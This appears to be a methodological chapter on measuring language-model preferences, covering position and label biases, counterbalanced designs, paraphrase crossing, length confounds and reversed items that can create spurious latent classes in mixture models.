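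Covering the wrong two cells is worse, because if option i keeps the label A in both orders, the position effect cancels but the label effect does not, and the estimated gap is 0.9 instead of 0.5. Chawla and colleagues draw two random letters for each pair before they vary the wording and the order, so each pair gets only two of the four cells. If the letters stay with the options, each pair's win rate includes the effect of its letters. These errors partly cancel in the overall ranking, but they make individual pairs deviate from any single set of utilities, and a mixture model may fit some of those deviations with an extra class.

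Listing B above A in a prompt is unusual, which may itself affect the answers. Labels with no natural order, such as two colours, reduce this problem. Mazeika and colleagues tried several label pairs, including Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, and 1 and 2, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the options very similarly under all of them. A high correlation between rankings is evidence that labels have little effect on the average preference, but they could still affect close pairs, where a small bias is enough to change the answer.

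### Longer lists and random order

With more than two options, showing every order soon becomes impractical. Five options have 120 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are options, and puts each option in each position exactly once. The simplest one rotates the list: ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB and so on. But B directly follows A in every order except the one where A is last, so any effect of A on the next option falls only on B.

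Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, add the rotations of the reversed list to those of the original, which gives ten orders for five options. They used these orders to test six open-weight language models that rated texts by choosing one of five described scores. On one set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last description in the list 31% of the time and the first 12%. With balanced orders and no position effect, each would be 20%. GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first. Ten random orders gave almost the same agreement with human ratings as the ten balanced ones. For the models whose agreement improved, about two thirds of the improvement came with the first three orders.

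Random order is therefore a reasonable choice for estimating an average, provided that the researcher records each order. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. They randomized the order of the tasks on every trial and included a position term in their Bradley–Terry model. The term was large for several of the language models.

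The number of answers each random draw controls affects whether a preference for the first option can create false latent classes. If the researcher draws a new order for every question, a language model that always picks the first option will give answers that look random, which wastes data but does not create classes. If one draw sets the order for a whole conversation or prompt version, the same model will appear to have perfectly consistent preferences within each conversation or version, but opposite preferences when the order is reversed, and this can look like two classes.

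| Design | Orders or cells per question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders of a pair | 2 | Whether position or label causes the effect |
| Both orders, labels crossed | 4 | Whether the effects change with the wording |
| All permutations of n options | n! | Little about order, but rarely affordable |
| Latin square | n | Effects of neighbouring options, unless the square balances those too |
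| Fresh random order | 1 or more | Chance imbalances, especially in small units |

A language model can still favour certain positions when the order of the options is balanced. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used a Latin square to present ten culturally different answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas. Across all 17 models combined, position had a negligible effect on how often each type of answer won, which the paper attributes to this design. A Latin square stops position from favouring a particular answer, but it can't make a model less likely to pick the first one. Pooling the models can also hide position effects, because the combined figure can be close to zero when some models favour early positions and others favour late ones, as Xu and colleagues found.

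### The cost of a balanced design

The number of cells in a full design grows quickly as factors are added. With two orders, two label assignments and four wordings, each of the 1,225 pairs among 50 options has 16 cells, for a total of 19,600. Asking each question ten times, as Mazeika and colleagues mostly did, takes 196,000 calls.

This design is now cheap to run on short answers. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, put the cost of GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, at 1.2 cents per thousand comparisons of short survey responses. At that rate, the whole design would cost about $2.40. It would cost far more if the model wrote out its reasoning first or if the options were long documents. An open model needs only one call per cell, because its token probabilities replace the repeated calls.

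If the design is still too large, it is better to drop pairs than orders. The single-preference model can connect options that were never paired directly, but it can't recover an order that the researcher never showed without the assumptions discussed above. Licht and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, but only in proportion to the number of options if each is paired with a fixed number of others. Fifty options, each paired with ten others, make 250 pairs, or 4,000 cells with the full set of orders, labels and wordings.

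### What averaging hides

Many studies show the options in both orders, add up the wins and discard the record of which order produced them. This removes the overall advantage of the first position, but it also makes preferences look weaker. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) calculates that when two options are close in quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the apparent effect of the difference by about 1 − D², where D is the share of choices for the first option minus the share for the second when the two are equally good. If a language model picks the first of two equally good options 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only about 36% of the effect remains. In real judgments of chatbot answers, Llama-4-Scout's averaged choices showed 54% of the sensitivity to quality estimated by a statistical model that included position.

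Averaging choices over option positions can produce two spurious classes. Suppose the utilities are the same under two wordings, but only one wording has a strong position effect. After averaging, both wordings give the same ranking, but the estimated utilities are much closer together under the wording with the position effect. A mixture model would then fit a decisive class and a hesitant one.

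Choice rates averaged over both orders also don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose A is 2 units above B, B is 2 units above C, and the position effect β is 2. Averaged over both orders, A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time. By the formula, A should then beat C 89% of the time, but the average is 94%. Cai and colleagues show that a position effect normally causes this mismatch, and that a single set of utilities generally cannot fit order-averaged data. With enough answers, a test would reject the single-preference model even though there is only one set of preferences. Keeping the orders separate and fitting β avoids this error.

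A single β may not be enough either. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, its position term is only an average, and the effect appears mostly when the two options are close in utility. Part of that pattern follows from the formula. With a β of 1.52, changing the order moves the win rate by 64 percentage points when the options are equal, but by only 7 points when they are 4 units apart. A researcher should therefore look for variation in the log-odds rather than the percentages.

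The order of the options can cause some of the variation in a model's choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments that tested whether language models prefer text written by language models, especially their own. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written, but 26% of its choices about other descriptions. Its own descriptions therefore won 63% of the time in the raw data, compared with 83% when counting only items where it made the same choice in both orders. Its apparent aversion to its own writing came almost entirely from position. Position effects can also change from run to run. When GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day, it picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. Fitting a mixture model to both runs could easily produce a separate class for each.

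The model should therefore let β differ between wordings and, where the data allow, between runs or groups of options. A useful first check is to plot each pair's log-odds in one order against its log-odds in the other. If β is constant, the points will lie along a line parallel to the diagonal, apart from sampling error.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

When a language model's answer changes with the order of the options, the model may have no preference, or one that is weaker than the position effect. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to distinguish these two cases. They asked three older models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to pick the stronger of two job candidates from their résumés, or the better of two colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four tiers of quality and only paired options from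 the same tier. They showed each pair in both orders, and asked about each pair of colours 50 times per order at each of three temperatures.

All three models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though the quality level at which they switched varied. GPT-4o mini, for example, favoured the first colour in the top two tiers and the second colour in the bottom two. A researcher who pooled all four tiers might find no position effect, while a mixture model might produce a "first" class and a "second" class.

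At temperature 0 a language model almost always gives its most probable answer, and at temperature 1 it draws answers according to their probabilities. Yin and colleagues used the difference to sort preferences into three types:

| Type | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders together |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Position decides | One option wins more than half the time |
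| Indifferent | Position decides | Each option wins half the time |

In the position model, this works because only the sign of the log-odds matters at temperature 0. If the gap in utility is larger than β, the better option wins in both orders. If it is smaller, position decides. The earlier example, with a gap of 0.67 and a β of 1.52, is a fragile preference. At temperature 0 the first option would always win, so option i would win exactly 50% of the time across the two orders, compared with 60% at temperature 1.

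Each combination of model and tier had one pair of colours, making 12 pairs. At temperature 0, position decided the choice in all 12, with the models choosing the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 pairs showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so the position effect had been hiding real preferences. In one pair of résumés where order had seemed to decide the choice, one candidate was 1.5 times as likely to win as the other.

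The result for the 12 pairs is weak evidence of how common such effects are, because Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently in the model answers and quality tiers did not clearly separate the two. The four pairs without a significant preference may still involve a weak one, since 50 answers per order are usually too few to detect a preference of 55% to 45%.

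Other studies have found smaller effects. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, gave 17 language models questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes and reversed the order of the possible answers. The models' average scores hardly changed, and scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models had a weaker preference for early positions than the human participants did. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found little or no order effect in GPT-4o, a moderate one in Llama 3.3 70B, and an extreme one in Llama 3.2 3B, which always chose the first option.

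Larger models may generally be less sensitive to order, as Mazeika and colleagues also report, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, picked the first response in more than 99% of the judgments that Liu and colleagues examined in both orders. The effect varies so much between models that a small effect in one is a poor reason to skip counterbalancing in another.

### Bias or indifference in *Utility Engineering*

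In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes answered "A" whichever option was listed there. They argue that this is how a language model shows indifference when the prompt forces it to choose. On their account, averaging over both orders is correct because a model that always answers "A" then scores 50% for each option, which is the right figure for a chooser that values both equally. Critics have instead read this behavior as position bias.

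In their main example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered a choice between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. They also show that utilities predict held-out choices much better if the data combine both orders.

A position bias would produce both results, so neither is conclusive. In the position model, the value of the money relative to the car grows with the sum. The car wins in both orders when the sum is small, the money wins in both when it is large, and position determines the choice in between. Combining both orders would improve predictions under either reading, because it removes much of the position effect from the data.

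If GPT-4o is indifferent over a range of sums between the extremes, the log-odds averaged over the two orders should stay near zero across that range, say from $2,500 to $3,500. If a bias is hiding a weak preference, they should rise steadily with the sum, even while "A" remains the most probable answer. The colour experiment supports the second reading for most of its pairs, although it used other models and much more similar options.

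Allowing ties provides another kind of evidence. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisited a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. It compared every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o's answers implied a ranking of countries. When the researchers added a "no preference" answer, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

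This suggests that a forced choice can produce a ranking where the language model would otherwise express no preference. The ranking may still be meaningful, because training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer to questions about nationality regardless of what it would choose if forced. A study of latent classes could offer a neutral answer in a random subset of its calls and check whether the model tends to give that answer for the same pairs where its forced choice depends on the position of the options.

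A class that always picks the first option should not be treated as a subagent with its own ranking, whether the cause is bias or indifference. If the cause is bias, the class is an artifact and should disappear when the statistical model includes a position effect that can vary between wordings. If it is indifference, the class should be grouped with ties and guesses, and its share indicates how often the language model has no preference.

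How a researcher treats order flips matters more when there are real classes. Suppose half of the openings in a study lead to a weak preference for i, with a gap of 0.67, and the other half to an equally weak preference for j, while β is 4 throughout. Averaged over both orders, i is chosen 51% of the time in one half and 49% in the other. A researcher who treats order flips as indifference would find no preference and no classes. One who reads the token probabilities for each order and fits β would find two groups with opposite preferences.

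## Crossing every question with paraphrases and formats

A study can easily show a pair of options in both possible orders, but it can try only a few of the unlimited ways to word a question. If a language model ranks options one way under "Which would you prefer?" and another way under "Pick the option you like more", a study may find two classes if it uses both wordings but only one class if it uses a single wording.

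### Building the set of prompt versions

The option descriptions, instruction, answer symbols and output format of a forced-choice prompt can vary separately. It is best to write variants of each part and use every combination, so that the researcher can see which part changed the answers. For example, four wordings of the options, three instructions and two sets of symbols give 24 prompt versions. With eight prompts that differ from one another in every part, the researcher could see that the answers changed but not which part changed them.

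Published prompts are a good source of variants because they are what researchers use. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) adapted most of its instructions and answer symbols from earlier studies.

The variants of each question should include complete reformulations as well as small edits, because latent classes that are not artifacts should appear under any reasonable wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests only small edits, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a complete reformulation as a new measuring instrument. That is too cautious for a study of latent classes.

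It is hard to guess which differences between prompts will matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted prompts by traits such as length, choice of verb and whether they gave the model a role, then measured how well models agreed with one another under each prompt. The traits explained 26% to 48% of the variation in agreement, but random groupings of five paraphrases explained about as much.

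### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

Language models can write paraphrases quickly, but they also change the meaning. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used one model to write paraphrases and two others to judge whether each asked the same thing as the original. Another model scored whether the paraphrase followed from the original and whether the original followed from the paraphrase, and the study kept a paraphrase only if both scores were above 0.75. Both directions matter because "You receive a green parrot" implies "You receive a parrot", but not the reverse.

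People should check at least a sample of the paraphrases. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave its human checkers a useful list of changes in meaning, including a flipped negation, a different number or name, a reversed comparison, and "may" in place of "must". Differences in style or word order did not count. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of mathematical and factual questions and agreed that the paraphrases kept their meaning in more than 92% of cases on every dataset. The language models' answers stayed inconsistent even under stricter paraphrase filters, so bad paraphrases were not the main cause of the inconsistency.

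These checks are not enough for questions about preferences. "200 of 600 people survive" and "400 of 600 people die" imply each other and would pass all of them, but psychologists have long known that such changes of frame alter people's choices. To measure how much rewording affects people, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had 150 Americans answer original and reworded questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They compared the share of unchanged answers with that of 17 language models, and most models were within the human range. If a rewording also changes people's answers, the researcher should probably treat it as a different question.

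Researchers should finish these checks before seeing any answers, so that they aren't tempted to drop a paraphrase that spoils the result. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) checked a Spanish translation of a political questionnaire this way and flagged ten of its 62 statements. Leaving out those ten did not reverse any of the robust differences they found between Spanish and English.

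### Changes that ask a different question

Adding a role is the most important change to keep out of the neutral set. Telling the language model "You are a hospital manager" changes the question to what a hospital manager would choose, so a different ordering is expected. If half of the prompt versions contain this role, a mixture model may well find a class that the researcher created by adding it.

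Roles are still worth studying in a separate experiment. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used prompts without a political identity for their main results, then repeated the questionnaire with five Argentine identities, such as *peronista* and *libertario*. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust difference between languages under the neutral prompts but did under four of the five identities. Mistral Large's robust differences under the neutral prompts did not appear under the identities. Results from neutral prompts may therefore not hold for prompts with a role.

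Output format is a borderline case. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires paraphrases to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Messing treats a change of format or reasoning as a separate factor, because it can affect how software reads the answers or even what the question measures. For example, a language model can refuse more easily when the prompt allows free text than when it demands a single letter.

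| Change | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | "Reply with only the letter" or "Give the letter and nothing else" | Neutral variant |
| Answer symbols | A and B, or 1 and 2 | Neutral variant |
| Output format | One letter, or an explanation followed by a letter | Separate factor, crossed with the neutral variants |
| Role | "You are a hospital manager" | Separate experiment |
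| Criterion | "Which do you prefer?" or "Which is fairer?" | Different question |

### Why every version needs every question

Giving each question its own randomly chosen wording saves calls, but it can make a language model look irrational even if it follows a consistent ordering under each wording. Suppose the model follows A > B > C under the first wording, B > C > A under the second and C > A > B under the third. If the researcher asks "A or B?" only in the first wording, "B or C?" only in the second and "C or A?" only in the third, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time. No mixture of consistent orderings can produce all three results every time. Asking all three questions in all three wordings would reveal the consistent ordering under each.

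Crossing is also the only way to measure how much the wording matters. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about language models that score texts. Scoring the same texts repeatedly with one phrasing doesn't show how another phrasing would change the scores. A simulated design with 210 texts and three phrasings recovered the effect of phrasing on average, but three phrasings give only a rough estimate in any single study.

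### Length and other features tied to an option

Crossing does not help with a feature that belongs to the option itself. If "You receive a pet parrot" is always short and a proposed law always takes three lines, every prompt version contains the same difference in length. Researchers often add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of i over j = θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + β

Here xᵢ is the length of option i, c is the effect of length and β is again the position effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that choices cannot reveal c if each option has only one length. For any number δ, adding δxᵢ to each option's utility and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted probability unchanged. If a language model chooses a long option over a short one 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, it may be choosing it for what it describes, for its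 length, or for both. Choices can reveal β, because the same option can appear first or second.

More data does not help to estimate c either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues fixed c at different values and refitted the utilities each time. In all 48 sets of judgments, the best log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places, even when they collected 26 times as many comparisons. A published estimate of c from such data therefore depends on an extra assumption, usually that utility is unrelated to length. That assumption was wrong for a set of news summaries, because people also rated longer summaries more highly, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

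The solution is to show the same content at two lengths and give both versions one shared utility. With 40 pieces of content, each in a terse and an elaborate version, the log-likelihood varied by 172.7 over a range of values of c, which is ample evidence for distinguishing between those values.

In choice data, the researcher can compare short A with short B, then long A with short B. If A wins 50% of the time in the first comparison and 73% in the second, c is 1. The extra words must not add content. For example, "You receive a pet parrot" could become "You are to be the recipient of a parrot, which you will receive as a pet".

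Describing the same option at two lengths matters for latent classes because the effect of length may differ between prompt versions. One class would then rank the long descriptions higher, and without paired lengths we couldn't tell whether it prefers long descriptions or the options they describe. Pairing lengths for a subset of the options may be enough.

### Comparing artifacts with real effects in *The Unsampled Truth*

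Knowing that wording changes the answers is of limited use without knowing how much content changes them. A shift of five percentage points from wording is serious if content also shifts the answers by five points, but not if content shifts them by 60. Schwager and colleagues designed their study to compare the two effects.

In one study, 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answered two personality questionnaires without reasoning first. These were the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Each prompt described one of five fictional people, and the model rated a statement such as "Is talkative" on a five-point scale. The answer was supposed to depend on the person described, but not on four other components that each had five variants: the wording of the persona, the instruction, the wording of the statement,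 and the answer symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). There were therefore 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and statement, or 3,125 for each statement.

For every prompt the team read the probabilities of the five answers. They measured the difference between two prompts by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. If all the probability moves from "neutral" to "agree", the distance is 1. Writing dᵢⱼ for the distance between prompts i and j, and N for the number of prompts, the total variation is

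SS_total = (1/N) Σ dᵢⱼ²

summed over all pairs of prompts. For a component k, SS_within(k) is the same quantity calculated separately among the prompts that share each variant, then added up. The share of variation that the component explains is

R²ₖ = (SS_total − SS_within(k)) / SS_total

and the *artifact share of explained variation* is

artifact share = (sum of R² for the four neutral components) / (the same sum + R² for the persona).

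If the persona explains 20% of the variation and the neutral components together explain 30%, the artifact share is 30/50, or 60%.

On the Big Five Inventory, answers to two prompts with the same persona and supposedly the same meaning differed by about half a step to a full step on average. In most models, the instruction and the answer symbols had larger effects than paraphrases of the persona or statement. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. Personas mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share exceeded 50% for some statements. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

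The artifact share counts four neutral components against one persona component, so it would be 80% if all five had equal effects. A share above 50% therefore means that the neutral components together have a larger effect than the persona, not that any one of them does. The result also depends on the personas, whose descriptions are mostly about work and hobbies and may have little to do with manipulativeness. More sharply contrasting characters would lower the share without making the models less sensitive to wording.

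Some of the paraphrases slightly change the meaning. One persona "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews", and a rewrite gives her "financial struggles" and "economic pressure". But persona wording had one of the smaller effects, so these changes cannot explain the main result.

The study has other limits. It covers only small open models, and much larger commercial ones may be steadier. It measures probabilities at the start of the answer, which can differ from what the model would go on to write. It never reverses the order of the answers. It also measures each component's separate effect but not the interactions between components, and Schwager and colleagues attribute much of the unexplained variation to those interactions.

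The method transfers easily to choices between two options. The distance between two prompts becomes the difference in the probability of choosing i, and the formulas reduce to an ordinary analysis of variance. The component the classes are supposed to follow, such as the openings described earlier, replaces the persona. Low sensitivity to wording is reassuring only if the answers respond to that component. Llama 3.2 1B hardly reacted to some changes, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process the changed part of the prompt at all.

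### Stable patterns and unstable estimates

Rewording can change the details of a result without changing the overall pattern, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues found. They gave five language models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. They sent each statement in a separate call and repeated the whole questionnaire four times. They then repeated the study with new machine translations, and with paraphrases made by translating each version into German and back.

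In the original versions, all five models were on the economic left in every language, and 14 of the 15 placements were on the libertarian side of the social axis. Correlations between answers to the original and paraphrased statements ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the 13 robust differences between languages, 12 kept their sign and stayed robust under the new translations.

Single estimates were much less stable. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on an axis from −10 to 10, but the difference vanished with the paraphrases. Qwen-2.5 had no economic difference between the two languages with the original wording, but was 1.5 points further left in Spanish with the paraphrases. The team collected the paraphrased answers in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause of these changes.

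A high correlation between versions is thus weaker evidence than it looks, because small shifts in the same direction on many statements hardly affect the correlation but add up in the total. Similarly, a study of latent classes could find that two wordings produce nearly the same ranking of 50 options while the class shares, or the order of a few close options, change considerably.

### Paraphrases as a sample of possible wordings

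A researcher who tests ten paraphrases usually wants to draw a conclusion about wordings in general, so the ten are a sample, like the participants in a psychology experiment. Psychologists use the term *fixed-effect fallacy* for treating sampled materials as if they were the only ones of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that many studies of prompts make a version of this mistake.

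Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that variation in wording can make significance tests find differences that don't exist. They had ten language models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper read a customer's request for a product and said whether they would be interested in buying it too. To measure the false positive rate, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two groups and compared the answers. A sign test, which counts how many shoppers favour each group, should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. With 50 shoppers, it found one in 31% to 72% of them for every model except one that always said yes.

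The sign test fails because a paraphrase can shift all the shoppers together. If one phrasing makes everyone slightly keener, the test counts 50 independent pieces of evidence where there is really one. Extra shoppers make this worse. (The paraphrases, which a language model wrote and checked, also include a request for "running shoes", which is narrower than "sneakers".)

Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the paraphrase as the unit:

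1. For each paraphrase, average the difference between the two conditions over all shoppers and repeats.
2. Average these differences over the paraphrases.
3. Flip the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random, recompute the average, and do this many times.
4. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the same comparisons with 50 shoppers, this test found a false difference 2% to 8% of the time. However, with only five paraphrases, the exact p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs and at least two of them are as extreme as the real data. With six paraphrases, it can be as low as 3.1%.

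In a study of latent classes, the same test can compare the win rates under two openings across prompt versions. The simulation for judging the gain in fit needs a matching change. The single-preference model should give option i the utility

θᵢᵥ = θᵢ + uᵢᵥ

under version v, where uᵢᵥ is a random shift drawn from a normal distribution. Each simulated data set should draw new shifts. Without them, the real answers vary between versions in a way that the simulated answers do not, and extra classes will seem necessary.

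### More paraphrases or more repeats

With a fixed number of calls, more paraphrases usually beat more repeats. For the win rate of a single pair, a simplified form of Messing's variance formula is

variance = τ²/V + s²/(VR)

where V is the number of wordings, R is the number of repeats of each, τ is the standard deviation of the win rate between wordings, and s² is the variance of a single answer within a wording. Repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose the win rate is near 50% and τ is 10 percentage points:

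| Wordings × repeats | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 100 | 11.1 points |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 6.6 points |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 5.4 points |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1 × 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |

A researcher who ignored wording would report a standard error of 0.5 points for the last design, which is 20 times too small. Messing found a similar problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge model and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong number.

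Helm and Priebe's experiments led them to the same advice. When they compared sneakers with boots, Ministral 8B showed a significant difference in 16% of samples with five paraphrases and 20 repeats, and in 67% with 20 paraphrases and five repeats. Part of that gap arises because their test is coarse with only five paraphrases.

Some repeats are still necessary because, with one answer per version, random variation between calls looks like an effect of wording. Comparing class profiles between versions also requires good estimates within each version, which can come from repeats, many questions, or token probabilities.

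Wording does not always matter much. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, effects involving the prompt accounted for 2.7%, and asking more questions was a better use of resources. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that crosses all the factors to find out where the variation lies before running the full design.

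### Prompt sensitivity that comes from reading the answers

Some apparent sensitivity to the prompt may come from faulty scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored a multiple-choice science test by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model marked Gemma 2's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

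In an even simpler case from Messing, one MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies broke off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, but counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

This is a serious objection to studies that read only the first token, including that of Schwager and colleagues. They reply that Qwen3 8B put almost all its probability on the permitted symbols, and its answers still moved by 0.63 steps on average between equivalent prompts. Stray tokens therefore don't explain the movement in this model, but Schwager and colleagues leave open whether its written answers would have moved as much.

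Reading the written answers still leaves some variation. When human annotators marked the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, even though average accuracy was stable. Jung and colleagues also read written answers. Most of their models were about as consistent across paraphrases as people, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire when the order of the answer options was reversed. Preferences may also vary more across versions of a question than factual answers do, because they have no correct answer to converge on.

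A study that relies on token probabilities should also collect written replies for a random subset of calls in every prompt version and check that both methods give the same choices. It should report how much probability falls outside the permitted symbols in each version. Even a permitted symbol can be misread, since "A" may mean option A or begin the sentence "A parrot would be nice", and "I" may be a Roman numeral or a pronoun. If these misreadings occur with only some of the symbol sets, a mixture model can put the misread answers in a separate class.

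## Reversed items and nonsense items

If every question in a study asks whether a language model would take a certain risk, a habit of answering "yes" will look just like a taste for risk. If some openings strengthen the habit and others weaken it, a mixture model will produce a bold class and a cautious class, and both may well persist however the questions are paraphrased.

A *reversed item* can expose this mistake, because it asks a question in such a way that the same preference requires the opposite response. These are the shares of "yes" answers that four possible classes might give:

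| Class | "Would you take the risk?" | "Would you avoid the risk?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers risk | 80% | 20% |
| Prefers safety | 20% | 80% |
| Tends to answer "yes" | 80% | 80% |
| Tends to answer "no" | 20% | 20% |

The first question alone can't distinguish a preference for risk from a habit of answering "yes". A *nonsense item* has no meaningful content, so no real preference should show, and any remaining pattern comes from how the language model responds to the format.

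### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer as the sum of a trait, a directional bias and noise. For respondent i and item j,

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is the tendency to answer high or low regardless of the item's content, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward item, such as "I worry about things" in a measure of neuroticism, and −1 for a reversed one, such as "I keep my cool".

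On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias gives an average of 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 gives 4 on both. More generally, if there are enough items for the noise to average out, the two means are

forward mean = θᵢ + bᵢ

reversed mean = 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ

Half the difference between them, added to m, recovers the trait. Half their sum, minus m, recovers the bias.

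Now compare many respondents. The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters both with the same sign, so their covariance across respondents is

Cov(forward, reversed) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of bias and trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reversed means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent, each mean has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², so the correlation is ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²). Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

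σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means no bias, 0 means a bias share of 50%, and +1 means only bias. With only a few items per respondent, noise pulls the correlation towards 0 and the estimated bias share towards 50%.

### Fifty-six language models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each language model saw each item in a fresh conversation. These are the correlations between forward and reversed means:

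| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between language models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the language models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74. Larger open models were slightly less biased, though the difference was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

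The bias also explains why questionnaires can look reliable when a language model fills them in. Psychologists usually judge reliability by *Cronbach's alpha*, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks on personality and risk, the language models' answers were less consistent when a larger share of the items was reversed, with a correlation of −0.95 (it was −0.41 for people). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would accept as excellent, when hardly any items were reversed, but the consistency disappeared when half were.

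These figures describe only differences between language models, although the study's title suggests more. If all 56 had exactly the same firm personality, the trait would not vary and bias would account for all the differences. A shared personality is probably not the whole explanation, because most estimated traits were near the midpoint of the scale, where answers that ignore content would put them. The limitation matters little for latent classes, since classes are themselves differences between units. A researcher can calculate the forward and reversed means for each opening or conversation and correlate them across units. A positive correlation suggests that the classes differ mainly in bias, even if the language model also has a strong preference that never changes.

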